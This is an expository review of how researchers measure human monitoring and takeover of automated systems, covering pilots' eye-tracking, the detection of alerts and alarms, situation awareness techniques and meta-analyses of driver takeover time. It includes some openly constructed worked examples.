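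*Transition entropy* applies the same idea to the matrix, measuring how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one. Naeeri and colleagues calculate the entropy of each row and average the rows, giving more weight to areas the pilot looks at more often. The pilot with the fixed cycle scores 0 bits, and the one who chooses equally between two instruments scores 1 bit. Transition entropy adds information about the order of glances, but it doesn't measure their relevance either.

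Researchers disagree on whether higher gaze entropy is a good sign. Naeeri and colleagues tested 20 licensed pilots on a desktop flight simulator. Between the first and last of four one-hour flights, average transition entropy rose from 2.1 to 2.7 among the more experienced pilots and from 2.8 to 3.3 among the others. They interpret higher values as a loss of alertness. Ayala and colleagues, summarising earlier work, associate higher entropy with more efficient processing. In studies reviewed by Sarter, pilots who felt threatened by an engine failure scanned more randomly and flew worse, but scanning also became more random when crews were sensibly searching for a fault they had been told to expect.

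A measure tied to the failure is usually more useful. Van Dijk and colleagues (2011), also covered in Sarter's review, showed six A320 crews in a research simulator a slowly growing difference between the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings. Crews who spent more time cross-checking the other pilot's display, which could have revealed the fault, tended to find it sooner. This is weak evidence because the study had only six crews.

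### What pilots look at when automation is flying

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the gaze of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, each flying a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator of that aircraft. The pilots spent 31 per cent of the time looking at the primary flight display and 25 per cent looking at the navigation display. They spent only 2.5 per cent looking at the *flight mode annunciations*, the short labels that show what the automation is doing, such as holding an altitude. A look at these labels lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display. The pilots mostly supervised the automation by watching the aircraft's behaviour, a method that fails when the automation is about to do something unexpected.

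Jarvis compared where the two pilots in a crew looked. The *pilot flying* controls the flight path, and the *pilot monitoring* checks it, handles the radio and watches the other pilot. Seventeen crews from two UK airlines flew arrivals into London Heathrow in a full-motion Boeing 737-400 simulator, with both pilots wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each pilot took each role once with the autopilot on and once with it off, in an order that varied between crews. The table gives the average time that the 32 pilots with usable data spent looking at two instruments during a 375-second stretch.

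| Role and autopilot | Attitude indicator | Navigation display |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, autopilot off | 212.8 s | 18.0 s |
| Pilot flying, autopilot on | 47.8 s | 52.5 s |
| Pilot monitoring, autopilot off | 58.5 s | 36.3 s |
| Pilot monitoring, autopilot on | 39.8 s | 50.5 s |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying moved most of their attention away from attitude. The pilot monitoring also looked at attitude less, rather than compensating. The crew's combined time on the attitude indicator fell from 271 to 88 seconds, while time on the navigation display rose from 54 to 103. Jarvis calls this *parallel monitoring* and suggests that it may explain some accidents that investigators have blamed on inadequate monitoring. In those accidents, both pilots may have been monitoring conscientiously but watching the same things.

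This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. All the scenarios were normal flights, so there was no failure for the crew to miss. The published dwell times are also totals, which cannot show whether both pilots neglected the attitude indicator at the same moment or took turns looking at it. Because both pilots wore trackers, the recordings could show this.

Jarvis also doubts the official advice to monitor the instruments during automatic flight as if flying by hand. With the autopilot on, the attitude indicator rarely shows anything pilots need to act on, so they gradually learn that looking at it brings little reward. Keeping up the manual-flying scan would take continual conscious effort, which Jarvis considers unsustainable.

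In a 2022 conference paper, *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues tested lower levels of automation. Twenty A320 pilots flew approaches to Toulouse in a full flight simulator, always with the autopilot off. The *flight director* shows the pilot what attitude to fly, and *autothrust* controls speed. The pilots had either both of these aids, only the flight director, or neither.

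With both aids, the pilot flying spent a larger share of time looking at attitude, where the guidance appears, and a smaller share looking at deviations from the path than with neither aid. When only autothrust was lost, the pilot looked more at the speed and engine readings. Pilots flew more accurately with the aids, and five of the 20 had to abandon the approach without them. Mercier and colleagues worry, however, that a pilot who follows the guidance may be slow to notice if it is wrong. They did not test this with faulty guidance.

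The pilot monitoring in the Toulouse simulator behaved differently from the one in Jarvis's experiment. The monitoring pilot's dwell shares did not change significantly with the level of automation, and their gaze was more evenly spread than that of the pilot flying, with an entropy of 2.06 bits against 1.93 (the maximum for the five areas used is 2.32). Both results can be right, because one pilot in the Toulouse simulator was always flying by hand, whereas engaging the autopilot in Jarvis's experiment changed both pilots' jobs.

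### How far the findings agree

Sarter's review covers about 25 eye-tracking studies, most of them with airline pilots in realistic simulators. Their broad findings are fairly consistent. Pilots flying on instruments by hand look mainly at the attitude indicator, and they look at it less when the autopilot is on. During take-off and go-arounds (abandoned landings), the pilot monitoring spreads their gaze more widely than the pilot flying, but on approach the two scan in much the same way.

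These effects vary greatly in size. In a 1978 experiment with seven airline pilots in an older Boeing 737 simulator, the share of looking directed at the flight director's instrument fell from 73 per cent in manual approaches to 52 per cent in automatic ones. In Jarvis's experiment, time on the attitude indicator fell from 57 to 13 per cent of the segment. The instruments, phases of flight and tasks all differed, so nobody can say how much of the difference between the two results is due to the pilots.

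Estimates for the mode annunciations vary just as widely. The 747 pilots spent 2.5 per cent of their time looking at them, and A340 pilots in a 1999 study spent 4.7 per cent. A 2015 analysis of ten airline crews in a NASA simulator reported about 12 per cent, but that figure counts the time when *either* pilot was looking. Sarter concludes that the findings are hard to combine because the studies differ in research questions, aircraft, flight phases, participants and areas of interest. A design team that wants a baseline for normal scanning would do better to record its own pilots with the existing display than to use a published percentage.

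There is even less agreement on the best order in which to scan. Sarter found only two studies that covered scan sequences in much detail. Mumaw and Billman note that researchers have validated a few scan patterns for a small set of readings on the primary flight display, but none for the wider task of managing the flight. Instructors therefore have reason to be cautious about using gaze recordings to correct a pilot's scan.

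### Glances away from the road

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Overall, drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do something unrelated to driving when the automation was on. Mental workload did not differ significantly between partly automated and manual driving.

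The individual studies conflict. Biondi and Jajo (2024) recorded 30 drivers on the road and found that they spent more time looking away from the road when the automation was on. Gaspar and Carney (2019) studied ten drivers and found longer glances at the car's displays but no difference in the average total time spent looking away from the road. In a 2020 simulator experiment with 29 drivers, Goncalves and colleagues found no difference in how much drivers looked at the centre of the road.

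Some of this conflict comes from the choice of measure. Noble and colleagues (2021) followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation active, the drivers looked away more often and for longer in total. Their longest single glances were also longer, but their average glance was not. A researcher who reported only the average would have missed these differences. For a takeover, the longest glances probably matter most, since a driver who looks away for half a second will rarely miss the start of a failure.

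Glances can also change over the course of a drive, so a short trial could easily miss an effect of automation. In a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, Miller and Boyle (2019) found no overall difference in average glance length between the automated and manual groups, but glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of the drive only in the automated group. More looking around isn't always bad. In another simulator experiment, drivers spent more time looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do when the automation was on.

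### Looking without understanding

All these studies measure where people look. The 747 experiment also tested whether people who looked at the right place understood the situation. The experimenters inserted mode annunciations that made no sense at that point in the flight. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at them, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that anything was wrong. Some of the others may have seen the oddity and dismissed it, because the false labels did not change how the aircraft flew, but none of them showed surprise or intervened.

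In another event in the same experiment, a change to the cruise altitude put the automation into a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent by itself. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was on before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label for the wrong mode but done nothing. Mumaw and Billman point out that these nine may not have noticed which mode it was, or may have read the label correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, which suggests they were not simply slow to act.

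*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) found a similar gap in driving. Some drivers of a car with supervised automation failed to avoid a hazard even though they were looking at it. A system that checks only whether the driver's eyes are on the road would have classified them as attentive.

Pilots can look at something without taking it in, for several reasons. Their minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and they can stare at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. People also miss what they do not expect. Mumaw and Billman cite the crash of Spanair Flight 5022, in which the crew visually checked the flaps before take-off but did not notice that they were set wrongly.

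The length of a fixation is an ambiguous sign of whether a pilot has taken in a reading. In a small 2001 study, five pilots looked 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at readings that they later recalled correctly, so a longer look may mean deeper processing. But experienced pilots tend to have shorter dwells than novices, apparently because they take in a reading faster. In the NASA simulator, pilots rarely looked at the mode annunciations for more than 8 seconds, and when they did, they seemed unsure what the label meant. Some researchers hope that tiny involuntary eye movements within a fixation will show whether a person has seen something or only looked at it, but recording them would need a tracker that takes about 1,200 samples a second, 40 times as many as Jarvis's.

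Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with what pilots say and do, and with questions about what they have understood. They regard an appropriate control action as perhaps the best evidence, because a pilot who changes the wrong mode to the right one has probably noticed and understood it. Gaze then helps to explain failures by distinguishing pilots who never looked at the mode label from those who looked but did not change the mode.

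The best argument for recording gaze is that a missing fixation can rule out that someone read a display, even though a fixation cannot prove that they understood it. Nobody can read a small label without looking at or very near it, but the argument is weaker for large or moving displays. Mumaw and Billman call awareness without a fixation unlikely rather than impossible, because pilots can notice a fast-moving airspeed scale, or the other pilot reaching for a lever, from the corner of the eye. Pilots can also hear a reading they never looked at. Before concluding that a pilot was unaware of the false airspeed, an analyst has to check that the tracker lost no samples at the critical moment, that the calibration still held, and that the other pilot had not read the number aloud.

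## Measuring whether alerts are noticed and understood

Eye tracking is of limited use with a horn or a spoken warning, because a pilot can take in or miss either one without moving their eyes. For any alert, evaluators want to know about *alert uptake*, which is whether the person notices the alert, understands it and uses it to choose an action. Certification often examines much less. Mumaw writes from experience in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* (2017) that approval of an airliner's alerts relies heavily on the opinions of pilots and other experts, who give a lot of weight to whether an alert exists.

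Mumaw, a NASA researcher, analysed 46 airline accidents and serious incidents from 1998 to 2014 and found a problem with the alerting in 42 of them. Some involved two hazards, so there were 54 failures. In 17, there was no working alert. In the other 37, the crew failed to detect the alert 11 times, misunderstood it 6 times, chose the wrong action 16 times and carried out the right action badly 4 times. These counts don't give failure rates, because it is hard to find out how often crews handle the same alerts well.

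Mumaw also had a category for alerts that crews gave too low a priority, but put no cases in it. This may be due more to the limits of accident reports than to how crews behave. Two crews continued approaches that were too high or too fast during continuous alerts. Mumaw counts both as failures of detection, but adds that the crews may have ignored the alerts deliberately because they thought they had the approach under control. A simulator trial has a better chance of distinguishing missed alerts from ignored ones.

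### Four outcomes behind one response time

The Boeing 737 used to warn crews of thinning cabin air only with a horn. A 2005 accident prompted Boeing to add a light in 2011 to help crews distinguish this warning from the one for a wrong take-off configuration. In the following constructed example, four pilots respond differently when the horn sounds during a climb in a simulator of the older design.

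| Outcome | Gaze | Speech | Controls and procedure | Questioning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Stays on the radio panel | Continues a radio call | No change | Recalls no horn |
| Noticed but misread | Goes to the flap indicator | Mentions the take-off warning | Silences the horn, checks the flaps | Recalls a take-off warning |
| Understood but judged unimportant | Goes to the cabin altitude gauge, then back to the radio | Says the cabin can wait | Silences the horn | Names the right problem and a reason for waiting |
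| Understood and acted on | Goes to the cabin altitude gauge | Calls for oxygen masks | Puts on a mask, opens the cabin altitude checklist | Names the right problem |

If response time ends when the pilot puts on the mask, the first three pilots all count as not responding. If it ends at the first button press, the second and third seem quick because they silenced the horn. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* notes that many pilots immediately react to an alarm by looking for a way to silence it rather than analysing what it means. Pressing the silencing button is therefore good evidence that a pilot noticed the alarm, but not that the pilot understood it.

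The procedure that a crew opens is more informative because they had to choose it. In two of Mumaw's three cases of unreliable airspeed, the crew knew that something was wrong with the airspeed but did not get to the appropriate checklist. The procedure still does not show whether a pilot never heard the horn or heard it and silently decided to finish the radio call first. The pilot's gaze might also be the same in both cases. Only questioning would distinguish them, and only if the pilot who delayed remembers the decision and admits to it.

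### Alarms that people do not hear

People with good hearing can miss a loud alarm when another task takes up their attention, which psychologists call *inattentional deafness*. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, had 28 general aviation pilots each make two landings in a flight simulator. An alarm sounded during both landings, once by itself and once while the pilot was dealing with wind shear. All 28 noticed the alarm when it sounded by itself, but 11 (39.3 per cent) did not report it or react appropriately during the wind shear.

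Only three of those 11 had made the easier landing first. For the other eight, the alarm sounded for the first time during the wind shear, and they did not hear it. Dehais and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure helps and recommend training with realistic cases. A practice session that plays every alarm could therefore remove much of the effect that a trial is meant to measure.

The experiment classifies pilots as deaf to the alarm from what they said and did, so some of them may have heard the alarm and dismissed it. Brain recordings offer a partial check. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots wore scalp electrodes while flying a motion simulator and listening for alarms. They missed 57.7 per cent of the alarms in the difficult scenario. Missed alarms produced a weaker brain response than detected ones, and the difference began about a tenth of a second after the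 sound, too early for a considered decision to ignore it.

Software classified each alarm as missed or not from the pilot's brain signals, with an average accuracy of 72.2 per cent. This is a modest result, since labelling every alarm in the difficult scenario as missed would have been right 57.7 per cent of the time.

In a simplified air traffic control simulation reported in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, 20 participants missed 28.76 per cent of alarms when they had few aircraft to guide and 46.21 per cent when they had many. They missed only 2 per cent when listening for the alarm was their only task, so poor hearing was not the cause. Adding aircraft that they only had to monitor did not significantly change how many alarms they missed. A trial that fills the screen with traffic but gives the controller few decisions to make may therefore underestimate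 how often controllers miss alarms.

The experiments are evidence that a busy crew can miss an alarm that everyone hears in a quiet demonstration. Their percentages are not miss rates for real alarms in service, because listening for a stream of test tones is a different task from noticing one unexpected warning during a landing.

### Separating true alerts from false ones

A person who acts on every alert never misses a true one, but may be unable to tell true alerts from false. To find out, the trial has to include both. An action on a true alert is a *hit*, and an action on a false alert is a *false alarm*. (Confusingly, "false alarm" can also mean the false alert itself.)

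In a hypothetical example, a control room operator receives 20 true alerts and 20 false ones, and can check each against other instruments. The operator acts on 18 of the true alerts and 6 of the false ones, so the hit rate is 0.90 and the false alarm rate is 0.30.

*Signal detection theory* explains these rates with two quantities. It assumes that each alert, together with whatever else the operator can see, gives some strength of evidence that the problem is real. The strength varies along a bell curve, and the curve for true alerts sits higher on the scale than the curve for false ones. The operator acts when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

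*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Here *z*(0.90) is 1.282 and *z*(0.30) is −0.524, so *d′* is about 1.81. If the operator had acted on true and false alerts equally often, *d′* would be 0.

*Response bias*, written *c*, describes where the operator puts the threshold:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

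This gives −0.38. A negative value means that the operator leans towards acting, and a positive one towards holding back.

Now suppose a second operator acts on 14 of the true alerts and 2 of the false ones. This operator misses six true alerts, compared with the first operator's two, but *d′* is again 1.81. The two operators are equally good at telling true alerts from false, and the second is more reluctant to act (*c* is +0.38). The extra misses are therefore not evidence that the second operator needs a better display. Training might make this operator more willing to act, and so might reducing the consequences of an unnecessary action.

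If *d′* is too low, encouraging operators to act will produce more false alarms along with more hits. They need better evidence, such as the raw sensor reading next to the alert. A redesign that let the first operator keep the 18 hits but act on only 2 false alerts would raise *d′* to 2.56.

An estimate of *d′* from 20 alerts of each kind is imprecise; the approximate 95 per cent interval for the first operator runs from 0.9 to 2.8. Because the calculation needs many alerts per person, it suits routine control-room alarms better than a surprise that each pilot can experience only once. It also does not show whether the operator failed to notice the two unanswered true alerts or noticed and dismissed them.

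### What repeated false alerts do

A more sensitive alert misses fewer hazards but gives more false alerts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* uses Joachim Meyer's distinction between *compliance* and *reliance* to explain how both kinds of error affect people. Compliance is acting when the alert sounds, and reliance is trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alerts mainly weaken compliance, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect, while missed hazards mainly weaken reliance.

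In laboratory experiments that produced the cry-wolf effect, most participants left a significant number of alarms unanswered when half or fewer were valid. Giving participants information to check whether an alarm was valid greatly reduced the effect, although workload from other tasks still influenced it.

*False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks from real operations around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. The alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close, and about 45 per cent of them were false. Facilities with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

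The two findings are compatible because controllers can see the traffic on radar and judge each alert for themselves, much like the laboratory participants who could check an alarm's validity. A pilot who hears a warning about something out of sight, such as a fire in a cargo hold, can't check it as easily, so the reassuring result from air traffic control may not apply. A simulator session of a few hours also poorly reproduces months of false alerts at work.

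### Finding out what the person thinks is wrong

Researchers can only infer a participant's diagnosis from actions and button presses, so they also ask about it directly. Most of the methods for asking aim to measure *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

The best-known method is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT). The experimenter pauses the simulator without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions, then scores the answers against the simulator's own data. In the cabin altitude example, the questions might be what the cabin altitude is, whether it is rising and which system has failed. The pause interrupts the takeover and gives the pilot time to think. The pilot can also infer from the questions what matters, and one asked about cabin altitude will probably watch it closely when the simulator restarts.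 The team can end the run at the pause, but then it can't measure the rest of the response. SAGAT also penalises a pilot who doesn't remember a number but knows exactly where to find it.

In the *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions during the task, while the displays are still visible, and records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. The method assumes that someone who understands the situation will answer faster. But each question is an extra task at a busy moment, and it can draw the pilot's attention to a gauge they had been neglecting. A slow answer may mean that the pilot was confused or just busy flying the aircraft. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) classifies both techniques as objective because they test what people know instead of asking them to rate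 their own awareness.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviewed 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. It found limited evidence of validity for most of the tools and the most extensive evidence for SAGAT. The review suggests SAGAT as current best practice, despite concerns about its usability.

Participants can also *think aloud*, describing their thoughts as they work. This can reveal a wrong diagnosis as it forms and ideas the pilot drops before acting on them. But talking may slow the work or change how the pilot reasons, and it interferes with radio calls. People also tend to fall silent when they are busiest, which is when the experimenter most wants to hear their thoughts.

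Analysts can study ordinary crew speech without disturbing the crew, because crews have to talk to each other anyway. If one pilot says "that speed can't be right", the analyst learns that the pilot noticed the problem and roughly when. Silence is much weaker evidence that a pilot missed the problem, since a pilot may understand it without mentioning it. One pilot's correct diagnosis also doesn't show that the other agrees, and a pilot may make a standard callout out of habit.

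In a *replay interview*, the participant watches the recording after the run and explains what they were thinking at each point. The interview cannot affect how the participant responds during the run, but the participant now knows how the event ended and may misremember having suspected the right fault from the start. Asking for an account before showing the recording helps, as does asking "What did you hear?" before "Did you hear the horn?". The team also has to hold the interview before explaining the failure to the participant.

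When a run contains a single surprise, recording the crew's speech and control inputs, then interviewing them over a replay, probably interferes least with the measurement. Pauses fit better in separate runs that don't need an undisturbed response time.

### Alerts and takeover time in 51 driving studies

Driving researchers often judge an alert by takeover time. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies of cars that the driver either has to supervise or can stop watching until prompted to take over. They found that takeover alerts were associated with a 64.7 per cent shorter takeover time, and head-up displays, which show information in the driver's view of the road, with a 14.8 per cent shorter one.

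These percentages come from a *meta-regression*, which fits one equation to average takeover times from many studies, with terms for factors such as traffic, age and the number of lanes. They don't show what happens when a manufacturer adds an alert or a display to a car. The equation appears in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation by Sekadakis. An alert lowers the predicted time by 4.081 seconds, and a head-up display lowers it by 0.934 seconds. Dividing each reduction by its percentage gives about 6.3 seconds, so the percentages seem to be shares of one common reference time, not comparisons with the same drivers without an alert or display.

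Studies with alerts may also differ from studies without them in other ways. A presentation from the European research project L3Pilot (2020) describes a larger set of 129 studies. Those with higher levels of automation tended to combine an explicit takeover request, a task unrelated to driving and a longer time before collision. The effects of features that usually occur together are hard to separate in a regression.

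Studies without a takeover request may also have timed drivers from the failure, so their takeover times would include the time drivers took to notice it. This difference in definition could explain some of the 4-second benefit of a takeover request. Sekadakis acknowledges that the studies define takeover inconsistently and that some don't report how much their drivers varied.

The estimate for urgency calls for particular caution because the equation adds 2.318 seconds when the takeover is urgent, whereas *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the meta-analysis of the 129 studies, found that drivers took over sooner in more urgent situations. The 51-study review is reasonable evidence that alerts are associated with faster takeovers. To measure how much time a particular alert saves, a team would need to randomly assign drivers to have the alert or not, and time both groups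 from the failure.

A faster takeover is not always better. In the 51-study review, shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes, perhaps partly because emergencies lead to both quick takeovers and these outcomes. Sekadakis also used a driving simulator to compare a basic interface with one that combined visual, sound and touch cues. With the richer interface, drivers became aware of the takeover request sooner and had fewer near-collisions, but they spent longer on the takeover, so an evaluator who measured only its length would have preferred the basic interface.

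### Several alerts from one fault

A crew that understands each alert on its own may still be confused when several sound together. US rule 25.1322 requires pilots to be able to detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when there are several at once. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that this is increasingly difficult because modern aircraft systems exchange data. When one system fails, each system connected to it can register the failure and raise its own alert.

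The NTSB report cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked pitot tubes from the succession of failure messages, or connect the messages with the right procedure. The NTSB also cites research suggesting that competing alerts can narrow attention and lead to late or badly prioritised responses. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out the accompanying alerts, so they could not show which procedure pilots would put first.

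The order in which a crew handles alerts can decide the outcome even if they do everything else correctly. In a constructed example, an electrical fault raises three alerts, whose checklists take 60 seconds for the electrical supply, 70 for a fuel pump and 80 for the cabin pressure. The crew must finish the electrical checklist within 150 seconds. They meet this limit if they do it first or second, which takes at most 140 seconds in total. If they leave it until last, they finish after 210 seconds, a minute too late. Testing each alert separately would miss this failure, because the crew would pass all three tests.

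The team should test the alerts together and decide beforehand which procedure the crew should follow first. It then records which alert the crew mentions first, which procedure they open first, and when they switch procedures. If a crew chooses the wrong procedure, the interviewer can ask during the replay whether they missed the critical alert, misunderstood it, or judged another more urgent.

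## Measuring takeover, procedural steps and recovery

A crew that understands an alert and picks the right procedure can still press the wrong switch, skip a step or finish too late. Evaluators measure this part of a takeover by timing milestones and judging how well the person performed. They need both measures because the person who touches the controls soonest may not recover best.

### Six milestones

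The table applies six milestones to the constructed motorway case and to the silent airspeed failure.

| Milestone | Car approaching a stopped lorry | Airliner with false airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the problem | First fixation on the road ahead | First fixation on the airspeed |
| Hands on the control | Hand touches the steering wheel | Hand touches the flight controls |
| First input | Steering wheel passes 2 degrees | Pilot disconnects the autopilot |
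| First effective input | Wheel has turned far enough to clear the lorry | Pilot sets a safe pitch and thrust |
| Procedure completed | Car is in the next lane | Crew finishes the airspeed checklist |
| System stable | Car runs steadily in its new lane | Aircraft holds its attitude and altitude |

People do not always reach these milestones in order. A pilot may disconnect the autopilot by reflex before looking at any instrument, and a driver's hand may already be on the wheel when the takeover request comes.

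Researchers count a driver's first input only when it passes a threshold. Liang and colleagues, in their review of time budgets, treat 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of brake travel as the usual sign of a conscious input. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, used 1 degree and 1 per cent, and counted the accelerator too. A low threshold can register a hand settling on the wheel as a decision to steer, but a high one delays the recorded input until after the driver has begun to respond.

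The first effective input has no fixed threshold, because how much input is enough depends on the situation. To find it in a simulator, an analyst can restart the vehicle model from successive moments in the log, with the controls held where the driver had them, and look for the earliest moment from which the car misses the lorry. This takes more work than reading a steering angle off the log, but it gives the end of the time required, which the first input does not.

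As with time to first fixation, the results have to include people who never reach a milestone.

### Judging how well the takeover went

A common measure of takeover quality is the *minimum time to collision*. The time to collision at any moment is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, and the analyst takes the smallest value during the takeover. In the motorway case, the car reached the next lane at 9.9 seconds and would have reached the lorry at 12.0 seconds. If the car stayed on a collision course until it was fully in the next lane, the minimum was 2.1 seconds.

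This measure depends partly on the time budget, which is how much warning the driver had. A driver who gets a request seven seconds before the obstacle cannot score more than seven seconds, however well they steer, while one with 15 seconds' warning can. When time budgets differ between trials, differences in the minimum can therefore come from the budgets as well as from how well the drivers responded.

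*Peak acceleration* measures how hard the vehicle braked, sped up or swerved. A high peak may mean that the driver panicked, or that hard braking was the only option left. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with 90 metres to stop must slow by at least 5 metres per second squared (the speed squared, divided by twice the distance). With 135 metres, it needs only 3.3. An analyst should therefore compare the peak with the minimum braking needed to stop in time, to avoid mistaking a late response for a rough one.

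*Deviation* is how far the vehicle strays from its intended path. For a car, it is often the standard deviation of its position in the lane, and for an aircraft it might be the largest error in altitude. A deliberate lane change inflates the standard deviation, so researchers have to start measuring after the car has settled in its new lane or measure its deviation from the planned manoeuvre.

Finally, the log records whether there was a collision or the system passed a limit, such as a stall speed or a minimum water level. This outcome matters most, but it gives little information about near misses, because a driver who clears the lorry by five centimetres gets the same result as one who clears it by two metres.

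The measures can also conflict. Braking hard raises the minimum time to collision but worsens the peak deceleration. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, add that abrupt braking puts pressure on the vehicles behind, which a measure of the gap ahead does not capture. Combining all the measures into one score would let a smooth ride make up for a near collision, so a team should decide which limits a takeover must respect before seeing any results.

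### What 129 driving studies found

The broadest evidence on takeover time comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, in which Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed average times from 129 studies of cars with at least partial automation. Across 520 cases, the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues' review.

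The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular car. It also combines takeovers that began with a request and those that began with a critical event.

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow drivers on average also tend to make their times vary more. In an invented example where the standard deviation is always 40 per cent of the mean, a driver two standard deviations slower than average takes 3.6 seconds when the mean is 2 seconds and 7.2 seconds when the mean is 4 seconds. A designer who allowed two extra seconds to match the rise in the mean would leave this driver 1.6 seconds short.

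To find out what affects takeover time, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and then fitted a model that combined the two. The within-study comparisons are especially useful because they largely avoid the problem with the 51-study regression described earlier.

All three methods agreed. Mean takeover times were shorter when:

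- the situation was more urgent;
- drivers were not holding a device;
- drivers were not doing a visual task unrelated to driving;
- drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment;
- the request used sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual request or none.

Age had no consistent effect. An experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which Liang and colleagues tabulate, shows the same thing and also how much traffic can matter. The drivers had to take over urgently when a sound alerted them. The figures are mean takeover times in seconds from the request, with standard deviations in brackets.

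| Traffic | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.58 (0.97) | 2.76 (0.88) | 2.41 (1.00) | 2.62 (1.29) |
| Medium | 3.32 (1.44) | 3.70 (0.97) | 3.41 (1.34) | 3.25 (1.41) |
| High | 3.52 (1.17) | 3.66 (1.24) | 3.41 (1.39) | 3.56 (1.10) |

Going from low to high traffic added between 0.90 and 1.00 seconds to the mean takeover time in every group. The phone conversation never changed the mean by more than 0.4 seconds, and in one group the mean fell. Presumably drivers in heavy traffic noticed the request as soon as the others but then had to look for a gap. A team that tested its car on an empty simulated road would underestimate takeover time in heavy traffic by most of a second.

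The type of alert made a smaller difference in a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, also in the review's table. Drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual request and 2.11 seconds to respond to one that combined sight and sound. For drivers watching a video, response times differed by 0.54 seconds between the slowest and fastest alerts. Adding a third type of cue to the best pair didn't make either group faster.

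The effect of earlier takeovers on a driver's takeover time deserves more attention than it usually gets. Many experiments put each driver through a series of takeovers. In the 2025 experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, each driver had nine, so only one in nine was a driver's first. Judging by the 129 studies, takeover times from such an experiment are probably shorter than those of drivers taking over for the first time.

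### People given longer often take longer

Liang and colleagues' review reports that drivers with longer time budgets generally take over later and better, a pattern Zhang and colleagues had also found. A takeover time of 6 seconds, measured with a 20-second budget, therefore does not show that the driver needed 6 seconds. The driver may have finished reading a sentence, put the tablet away and checked the mirrors before steering. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so, because researchers cannot separate the two using most published takeover times.

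The short takeover times seen in emergencies may not be the real minimum, because a driver with very little time may turn the wheel before understanding what is ahead. The review cites experiments in which drivers with tight time budgets took over quickly but poorly, and overreacted.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds between the takeover request and the hazard, but their reactions were safest and least demanding with seven. Tan and Zhang found that drivers' awareness of the situation was best with 16 to 30 seconds. These results are easier to reconcile if the best warning time depends on what is being measured.

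Liang and colleagues cite studies in which safety stopped improving much once the time budget was long. They also cite a concern that drivers might mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms and ignore them. They propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows past the predicted takeover time and getting worse when it becomes needlessly long. The evidence for the improvement is decent, but the evidence for the decline is weaker. In a 2025 preprint of the review, Liang and colleagues called the whole relationship a hypothesis that still had to be validated and quantified.

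The review also proposes cars that predict how long a driver will take and add a buffer to set the time budget. The prediction is circular, because the budget itself affects how long drivers take. In an invented example, drivers take 1.5 seconds plus a fifth of whatever budget they get, and the designers want a buffer of 4 seconds. They measure drivers with a 20-second budget, record 5.5 seconds, and set the budget at 9.5. Drivers then take only 3.4 seconds, which leaves a buffer of 6.1. If the designers had measured with a 3-second budget, they would have recorded 2.1 seconds and set the budget at 6.1. Drivers would then take 2.7 seconds, which would leave a buffer of 3.4. Only a budget of about 6.9 seconds gives the 4-second buffer, and the designers cannot find it without testing several budgets.

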